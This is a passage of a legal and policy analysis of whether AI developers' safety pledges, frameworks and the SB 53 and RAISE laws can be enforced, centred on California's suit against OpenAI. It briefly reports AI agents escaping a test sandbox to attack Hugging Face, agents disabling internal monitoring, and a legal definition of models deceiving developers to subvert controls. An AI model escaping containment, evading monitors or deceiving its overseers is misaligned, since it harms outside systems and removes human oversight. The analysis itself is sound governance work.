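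Frameworks often pair a fairly definite trigger with an open-ended response. Meta promises in its framework that if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The promise is firmly worded, but Meta decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the mitigation worked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

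### Clauses that let a developer change the promise

All twelve frameworks provide for updates, with good reason, since tests and attacks change. But this also lets a developer avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, notes that developers design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

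OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further by letting the company relax its requirements in response to what a competitor does. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) criticises this as permission to lower standards if a rival releases first. Under the clause, which dates from April 2025, OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Of these conditions, an outsider could easily check only the public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said more loosely that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

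There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a developer that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But when one developer relies on its clause, it can trigger another's. Suppose A, B and C each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor releases a similar model without them. If C releases such a model, A and B are both free to relax their safeguards. If A wrongly believes that C has done this, A might relax its own safeguards and thereby free B to do the same. A and B can also seldom observe, let alone prove, whether C's safeguards are comparable.

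### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest attempt to check whether companies kept a set of AI pledges is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, published in August 2025. They found no criteria in the commitments for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they wrote their own. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

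OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for all 16 companies was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership may not explain this difference, because the members were also among the largest developers and had the most to report.

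| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and origin of content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

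The top score, for watermarking, overstates the industry's performance. Many companies received full marks because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The lowest score concerns the subject of the model clause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, and nobody met all three. Only Anthropic gave public evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. (The study is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. The text gives it zero for weight security, but the detailed scores give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent.)

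Because the promises were vague, the researchers had to set much of the standard themselves. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, they looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection passed. The phrase "advancing AI safety research" is just as vague, but evidence for it is easier to publish, and twelve companies passed. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A judge enforcing the same words would have to make these choices too, and the company could lose money as a result.

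Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. They discussed the rest with their colleagues until everyone agreed. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers shared a rubric they had helped write, and readers without a rubric would probably disagree more often. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents.

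The scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A company may have scored zero because it did nothing, because it kept its arrangements secret, or because it does not develop models and the promise hardly applied to it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company could also earn a point by describing an access rule that its staff ignored. The 17 percent score for weight security therefore reflects what outsiders could verify, and companies may have done more or less than it suggests.

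Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the pledges had changed what companies did, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show it was met, suit each company's role in the industry, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists what it has done under each of its commitments, but they do not endorse the company's view that these actions are enough.

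### Departures and replies in 2026

Evidence since the end of 2024 comes mostly from individual episodes. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) says that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Anthropic said that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other developers matched them, and the new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The old policy allowed revisions, so Anthropic changed its promise rather than breaching it, though the difference might not matter to someone who had relied on the old version.

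OpenAI's departure from its promise is easier to document. In May, it promised in its framework to publish tiers, but it published none for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

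OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that this older framework does not assess loss of control, so OpenAI's reply does not account for one of the four promised assessments. The group found the gap using only published documents. If OpenAI had promised only to "take loss of control seriously", those documents would have proved very little.

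The "Critical" rating may also have led OpenAI to keep a promise. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with that rating even during development. Voss reports that in August, after the rating, OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks. If that account is right, the company accepted real disruption to its business. The episode does not settle whether the safeguards were sufficient when OpenAI released Astra in September, because the framework leaves that judgment to the company.

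Internal documents could change the assessment of any of these episodes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A claimant suing over an efforts clause would ask for those warnings first, because they predate the hacking.

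### Whether a pledge is a contract

Even if a developer clearly departs from a pledge, nobody has a claim in contract unless the pledge was an offer that someone accepted, giving something in return. Courts usually treat announcements to the public as information or advertising. The best-known exception is *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1892. The company had promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won the £100. Unlike the company, which asked readers to do something specific and named what they would receive, AI developers don't ask readers of their safety frameworks to do anything.

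A paying customer has a better argument, because it can say that the framework was part of what it bought. American passengers made a similar argument after airlines shared their personal data despite privacy policies on the airlines' websites. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed a claim against Northwest Airlines, partly because general statements of policy are not usually contracts and the passengers did not say they had read this one. A judge in New York was more receptive to a claim against JetBlue the next year, but dismissed it because the passengers had suffered no loss that contract law compensates. A customer of an AI developer would face both problems, but could avoid the first by having its own contract refer to the framework, preferably to a specific version.

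American courts can sometimes enforce a promise even if nobody gave anything in return for it, under the doctrine of *promissory estoppel*. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect that someone would act on it, someone must have done so, and enforcement must be necessary to avoid injustice. In England the doctrine is mostly available only as a defence, so it would rarely give anyone a right to sue.

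*Barnes v. Yahoo!*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2009, shows how specific a promise may have to be to support a legal claim. A woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo's website. After she had complained for months, a Yahoo executive called to say she would personally take the matter to the staff responsible, who would deal with it. Yahoo then did nothing for about two months. The court let the woman pursue a claim based on that call, but said that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and that a company could avoid liability by stating that it did not intend to be bound. A frontier safety framework is much closer to the general policy than to the telephone call.

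Suppose that A has pledged not to release a dangerous model without strong safeguards, and that B relies on this and spends $50 million delaying its own model to add similar ones. A then releases its model without safeguards. Clauses about competitors would help B, because they show that developers expect to react to each other's safety decisions. But A's power to revise its framework would weaken B's case more than these clauses help it, because a reasonable competitor knows that A may change the pledge next month. B would therefore find it hard to show that it was entitled to rely on the pledge. Even if B won, a court could limit the award to the $50 million and refuse to compensate B for the customers it lost.

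The U.S. government would not have much of a contract claim over the White House commitments either. It gave the companies nothing in return that obviously counts as legal consideration, and the text describes what they intend to do until regulations cover the same issues. Members of the public would have an even weaker claim, because American courts seldom let outsiders sue for breach of a government contract unless the contract shows that the parties meant to give them that right. The victim of an attack with a stolen model would therefore sue for negligence rather than for breach of the pledge. Regulators can act under consumer-protection or AI laws without a contract.

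### What a signed agreement changes

In September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) It was the first document that leading developers had signed together since the run of hacking incidents that summer. The accord calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

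It is possible to check whether a company has the auditor and the board committee. The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which sounds more like a promise of a result than of effort. But none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings, the flaw that Wang and colleagues identified in the 2023 commitments.

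Anthropic has since done more than the text requires. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that it gave six METR staff access to its offices, computers and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in categories that Anthropic itself defines in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. A similar right of access would give B much of what it lacks under the model clause.

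One signatory of the accord would find it hard to sue another for breaking it. Six companies made promises in one signed document, and an exchange of promises can satisfy the requirement that each side give something. The text states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted by Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But it also makes every company responsible for "its own technology", so Google would struggle to show that Meta had promised Google anything.

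The signatories probably did not intend a legal obligation either. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and the companies state in the text that they will act "regardless of whether this is required", which suggests that they did not think they were creating a requirement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments. The House of Lords considered comparable wording in *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* (1924). Three paper-goods companies had signed a detailed agreement but called it an "honourable pledge" outside the jurisdiction of the courts. The judges gave effect to that clause and held that the agreement was not legally binding. Trump's remark carries less weight than a clause in the document would, because courts look mainly at what a reasonable reader would understand the parties to have agreed.

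Two developers, A and B, could remove these doubts by signing a contract stating that each makes its promises to the other, that both intend to be legally bound, and how much a party must pay for a breach. B would then have a right to sue A that no public framework gives it. A would also need B's consent to change its duties. If the contract instead let A rewrite its safeguards whenever it liked, a court might find that A had promised nothing. Requiring A to give 90 days' notice, and keeping the old duties in force until the notice period ends, would reduce that risk.

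The developers could deal with a third company in a similar way. The contract could let either side withdraw on notice after an agreed outside evaluator confirms that the competitor has released a comparable model without the safeguards, rather than letting each side relax its own safeguards when it thinks the competitor has done so. The side that withdraws would then have to give a reason that the other could check.

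Antitrust law can restrict agreements between competitors on how they run their businesses, which is one reason AI developers may prefer parallel public pledges. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a special waiver suggests. A minimum standard for guarding model weights should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models, because it does not directly limit what customers can buy.

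## Enforcement of AI safety statements under consumer and AI law

A safety pledge on a developer's website may create no contractual duty, but the developer can still break other laws if the pledge misleads the public. A regulator suing over a misleading statement has to show that the statement did not match the facts, but not that anyone gave the developer something in return for it. California's Attorney General made this kind of claim in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI partly over what it had told people about the safety of its testing.

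### What makes a statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission's cases against Wyndham and LabMD reached the appeal courts as disputes about unfairness, which concerns the harm that weak security causes. The FTC can also sue over deception. Its 1983 policy statement, which courts still follow, sets out three requirements: the company's claim or omission must be likely to mislead, it must be judged from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it presumes that express claims are material.

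Wyndham told customers in its privacy policy that it protected their data by "using industry standard practices", which is close to the wording of the model clause. The FTC called this deceptive, and in 2014 the trial judge let the claim go ahead alongside the unfairness claim. The appeal concerned only unfairness, and Wyndham then settled, so no court decided whether the statement was false. A judge deciding that would have needed the same evidence about other companies' security that B would need under the model clause.

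The tense of a pledge also matters. "A maintains reasonable safeguards" describes the present, so it is false whenever the safeguards fall short. "A will use best efforts" is a promise about the future, and traditional fraud law treats a broken promise as a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it. The FTC has been less forgiving, and since the late 1990s has brought many cases against companies that broke their privacy promises. Deception law lets a regulator sue without a contract, but if the promise was one of effort, the regulator would still have to prove how hard A tried.

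Materiality may be harder to show for AI safety than for data security. Hotel guests care what happens to the card numbers they hand over. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help may not care how its developer isolates experimental models, though a bank that lets AI agents into its network probably does.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order, like the one against GoDaddy, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys it. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI. Even in final form, such a statement only describes how the agency intends to use its powers and does not bind a court. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over dangers to consumers' digital security, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

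The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising costs it sales. If an AI developer won customers from a rival by advertising safeguards it did not have, the rival could seek damages even without a contract between them. The rival would have to prove that the statement was advertising, that it was false, and that it cost the rival business. A safety framework published on a policy page might not count as advertising.

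### The limit of puffery

Puffery is a statement too vague or promotional for the law to treat as a factual claim. The usual justification is that no reasonable person relies on a boast. A more practical one is that a court can't find a statement false if no evidence could contradict it.

Johnson & Johnson's statements while courting Auris included both puffery and what the court held to be fraud. The assurance that Auris would find a "global candy store" at its new owner was puffery, and it is hard to think of a document that could disprove it. The chief executive's assurance about the $100 million payment for the lung treatment, which the court held to be fraud, was also optimistic, but it concerned a particular payment that his own team had reason to doubt.

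*SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024) distinguished general statements about security from specific ones. SolarWinds sold network-management software, which Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security for fraud. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered their boasts about the company's commitment to security too general for an investor to rely on. He let the SEC proceed over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described particular practices, including a strong password policy and limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that one password was "solarwinds123" and that many employees had far more access than they needed.

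At that stage the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. In November 2025 the SEC and the defendants jointly asked the court to end the case, and the SEC added that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The ruling is therefore evidence of where one judge drew the line, but not of how hard such a claim is to prove. Securities fraud also requires more than FTC deception does, including some degree of fault.

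On this reasoning, "we take misalignment seriously" is puffery, while "our test systems have no connection to the internet" is a factual claim that an engineer could check. "Appropriate safeguards" falls between them. A judge might dismiss the phrase if it stood alone, but treat it as a factual claim if the same page described the safeguards.

This distinction gives developers a reason to say less. A company that lists its controls risks a lawsuit whenever one of them lapses, while a competitor that offers only vague assurances does not. Deception law cannot correct this because it does not generally require companies to describe their safety practices, though two states now require them to do so.

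### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

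The developer still decides what to promise on each subject. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. If a developer's framework requires two people to approve every copying of its weights, a single unapproved copy is a breach, however hard the developer tried to prevent it. If the framework promises "appropriate access controls", the state must first prove what was appropriate. If the developer writes that it "may utilize" a procedure, as xAI did, the state has almost nothing to enforce.

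A developer may also change its framework, even to lower its own standard, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer accused of breaking a rule could therefore argue that it had already dropped the rule and that the deadline for announcing the change had not passed.

SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages that risk, and about whether it follows its framework. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so the exemption would not cover a careless claim that an executive sincerely believed, or a plausible one that the executive knew to be false. A court would therefore have to judge reasonableness, and would face the difficulties that experimenters have found in such judgments.

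But the exception covers only statements. A developer that breaks a rule in its framework cannot excuse the breach by showing that it acted reasonably, unless the framework promised only reasonable conduct. The duty to comply is therefore stricter than both the ban on misleading statements and most efforts clauses.

The law also requires developers to keep and file records. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An investigator therefore knows which documents to request, while B, under the model clause, often would not.

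New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53, including the exception for good-faith and reasonable statements, but differs in several ways. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
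|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
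| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The words "in detail" may give New York's Attorney General, but not California's, an argument against an empty framework. The RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue, so B could not sue A under it.

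Under both laws, the penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists these grounds for California, where the Attorney General enforces them, according to another firm, O'Melveny. The penalties are small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a developer facing a $1 million sanction would never spend more than that to avoid it, and in the earlier examples it took a sanction of $200 million to induce serious spending on security. The laws may influence developers more through investigations and bad publicity than through fines.

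### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September 2026 accusation against OpenAI shows that some breaches can be identified with little judgment. Three successive releases lacked the risk tiers that OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, and the system cards (the reports that accompany new models) had no section on any of the four risks. Forlini reports that Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told *Fortune* that SB 53 leaves the rules "totally up to" the companies, which then have to follow them.

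OpenAI denied any breach and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, so a court would first have to decide which document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the newer one, OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That would answer only part of the accusation, because SB 53 requires a developer to summarize its risk assessments and their results in the report it publishes with each new model. If OpenAI never assessed loss of control in the promised way, it would have no summary to publish. The good-faith exception would not help it on either point, because the complaint is about omissions, not statements.

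The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting each of the three releases as one violation would give a maximum of $3 million. Counting each of the twelve missing tiers, four for each release, might raise that to $12 million. Under New York's scale, the same counts would give $7 million and $34 million. The Midas Project cannot collect any of this, and the accusation remains unproven until the Attorney General takes it up and a court agrees.

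### Why the reporting rule did not apply

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many people expected this to be the first serious test of SB 53. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

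SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways. Three require harm, either death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. In practice, the latter means a single incident linked to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. Nobody reported such harm at Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

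The last point is open to question. The fourth definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and such a test is arguably not designed to elicit deception of the people running it. The state could still conclude that the incident did not show enough of an increase in catastrophic risk. An official would have to judge a probability to decide this, which is much harder than counting injuries.

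A report would have gone to the state, not the public, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public-records law. The duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so an incident that nobody had to report may still reveal a breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

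OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August to expand it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and to strengthen cybersecurity during development. Such a rule would have applied directly to the events of July. Without one, the Attorney General turned to older, more general laws.

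### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the Hugging Face attack, according to BBC reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Everything in the complaint is an allegation, which Bonta makes "on information and belief", the usual formula for facts a plaintiff does not know at first hand.

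Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it had "appropriate safeguards" throughout the development of its products. His introduction summarises these assurances and contrasts them with what he says happened.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and kept test sessions under constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later | Alerts, staff messages, records of who was on duty |
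| It tested models in secure environments, strong enough to contain them | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous | Design documents, earlier warnings of weaknesses |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed, during tests and training, protections that it builds into released models | Test settings, and what OpenAI had told the public about them |

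He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If internal documents confirm this, they would be the strongest evidence in the case, because the court could compare the company's conduct with its own rules instead of debating what is reasonable. The judge in the Johnson & Johnson case relied on such a comparison.

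The complaint also refers to more than 80 occasions on which, Bonta says, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing. The number alone proves little, because a company that looks carefully for such episodes will find more of them than one that does not, and OpenAI says that most of the cases it has identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. Using the count as evidence against the company that kept it creates the incentive that worried Ramakrishnan. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

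The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended this or that any particular customer relied on a statement. The statement does not have to describe a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. It held 4–3 that a company's statements to potential customers about its own operations are commercial speech, which receives less constitutional protection than political debate. OpenAI's descriptions of its testing could be treated the same way, although OpenAI may reply that some appeared in research papers addressed to other scientists.

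The public-nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The paint in that case was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has closed the weaknesses its agents exploited in July, so nothing remains to abate. Bonta will point to the later incidents as evidence that the danger continues. The Florida Attorney General made the same two kinds of claim in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI over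 harm to ChatGPT users.

Bonta is seeking an order changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and the surrender of profits from the conduct he calls risky. (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, writes that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the caption lists penalties and equitable relief instead.) The penalties could far exceed those under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people and counted one violation for each, the maximum would be $250 million, comparable to the sanctions in Calfee and Craswell's examples.

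When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He now alleges that OpenAI prioritised growth and speed over safety. "Prioritised" is vague, but a court can give it some content by looking at occasions when safety and speed conflicted, such as a decision to continue a test after a warning.

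### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said that since July OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct such behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models staged similar attacks.

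Pusateri's first point is an argument from industry custom. If every leading developer has the same problem, that is some evidence that reasonable care cannot yet prevent it, although under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can find a whole industry careless. The argument is a weak answer to the deception claim, because a company that told the public its tests were under constant oversight cannot defend that statement by showing that its rivals' tests also lacked it.

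The improvements since July may help each side less than it hopes. California's rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using a precaution taken after an event to prove that the defendant was at fault for it, but allow other uses, such as showing that the precaution was feasible. OpenAI has said that its stronger security required "substantial engineering work" and caused costly delays to research. Both would be relevant to whether a reasonable developer would have taken the same steps earlier.

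The independent reports also do not establish whether OpenAI was careless, which is what the court most needs to know. Mission Local reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, the groups agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded, so they could describe only what the agents did.

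Bonta has had trouble getting the missing evidence himself. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. If a state with subpoena power had to sue before seeing most of the documents, B could expect no better under the model clause.

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint in court when the first reports appeared on 16 and 17 November, and those reports mention no ruling. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI may begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding that request, the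 judge would assume the alleged facts are true, as Engelmayer did in *SolarWinds*.

### What the court must decide about "safeguards"

If the case survives that stage and does not settle, the court will have to answer several questions about a word that OpenAI used often and, according to Bonta, imprecisely.

1. Did "appropriate safeguards" state a fact? OpenAI can argue that "appropriate" expresses an opinion. Bonta's answer would be that OpenAI explained what it meant, by describing its monitoring and its secure test environments.

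2. Which models did the word cover? A developer may have good reason to switch off protections in order to measure what a model can do. But someone who reads that safeguards apply "throughout development" may assume that they apply to experimental models too. The court will need OpenAI's exact words, with any qualification printed beside them.

3. Did OpenAI claim to have safeguards, or to have safeguards that would work? The escape does not disprove the first claim. It comes close to disproving the second, if OpenAI told the public that its environments could contain its models.

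4. What did OpenAI know when it made each statement? A description of its monitoring could have been accurate in March and misleading in June, once warnings had arrived. The judge or jury will know about the attack, so hindsight bias will make the warnings look clearer than they were.

5. Who was listening, and did they care? An ordinary ChatGPT user and a company's head of security would read "sandbox" differently, and only one of them is likely to choose a product because of it.

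6. For the nuisance claim, were the safeguards good enough? Here the court must judge the testing itself, whatever OpenAI said about it, and weigh the danger to outsiders against the value of finding out what a model can do before its release.

7. What would an order require? An instruction to maintain "adequate safeguards" would invite the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*. Bonta could ask instead for particular measures, such as a person on duty with the power to stop any test of hacking ability, an outside check of the test environment before each one, and a deadline for telling anyone whose systems an agent has entered.

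## How a safeguards clause between AI developers would be tried

California can sue OpenAI over assurances that the company gave the public, but developer B has to sue on the contract to enforce a promise from developer A. No court has tried a contract claim about the security of model weights, so any prediction has to be by analogy with disputes over beer, drugs, surgical robots and hotel computers.

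### The dispute

Suppose A and B sign in January and choose Delaware law and its Court of Chancery. In March, A copies the weights of its best model to a research cluster so that its scientists can work faster. In July the weights appear on a file-sharing site, and a former employee of A tells B that a thief took them from that cluster.

A's lapse could be gross or marginal. In the gross version, A had switched off the rule that two people must approve any copy, and 600 employees and contractors could download the weights. A manager had twice refused a security engineer's request to restore the rule, because it would delay the scientists by a week. In the marginal version, A kept the rule and limited access to 40 people, but it spent five months putting off a $4 million system that caps how fast data can leave the cluster, and it left three of its twelve security posts vacant. The thief used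 a previously unknown software flaw and probably worked for a government.

The contract might contain any of these promises:

- Best efforts: "Each developer will use best efforts to prevent theft of its model weights."
- Industry standard: "Each developer will maintain safeguards consistent with industry-standard practice."
- Own secrets: "Each developer will give its model weights safeguards no weaker than those it gives its own most valuable secrets and those it states in its safety framework."

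The former employee's account probably gets B past a motion to dismiss. Delaware's state courts ask only whether B could conceivably win on the facts it alleges, a lower standard than the federal plausibility test. B can then demand documents. Alacrita's *Assessing Reasonable Efforts in Biopharmaceutical Licensing Disputes*, a guide from a consulting firm that sells expert testimony, lists what to look for in a drug case: how the company set priorities, what it budgeted and spent, who worked on the project, and which competing projects got the resources instead. B would ask for the same kinds of records about the cluster, along with the access logs.

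| | Best efforts | Industry standard | Own secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
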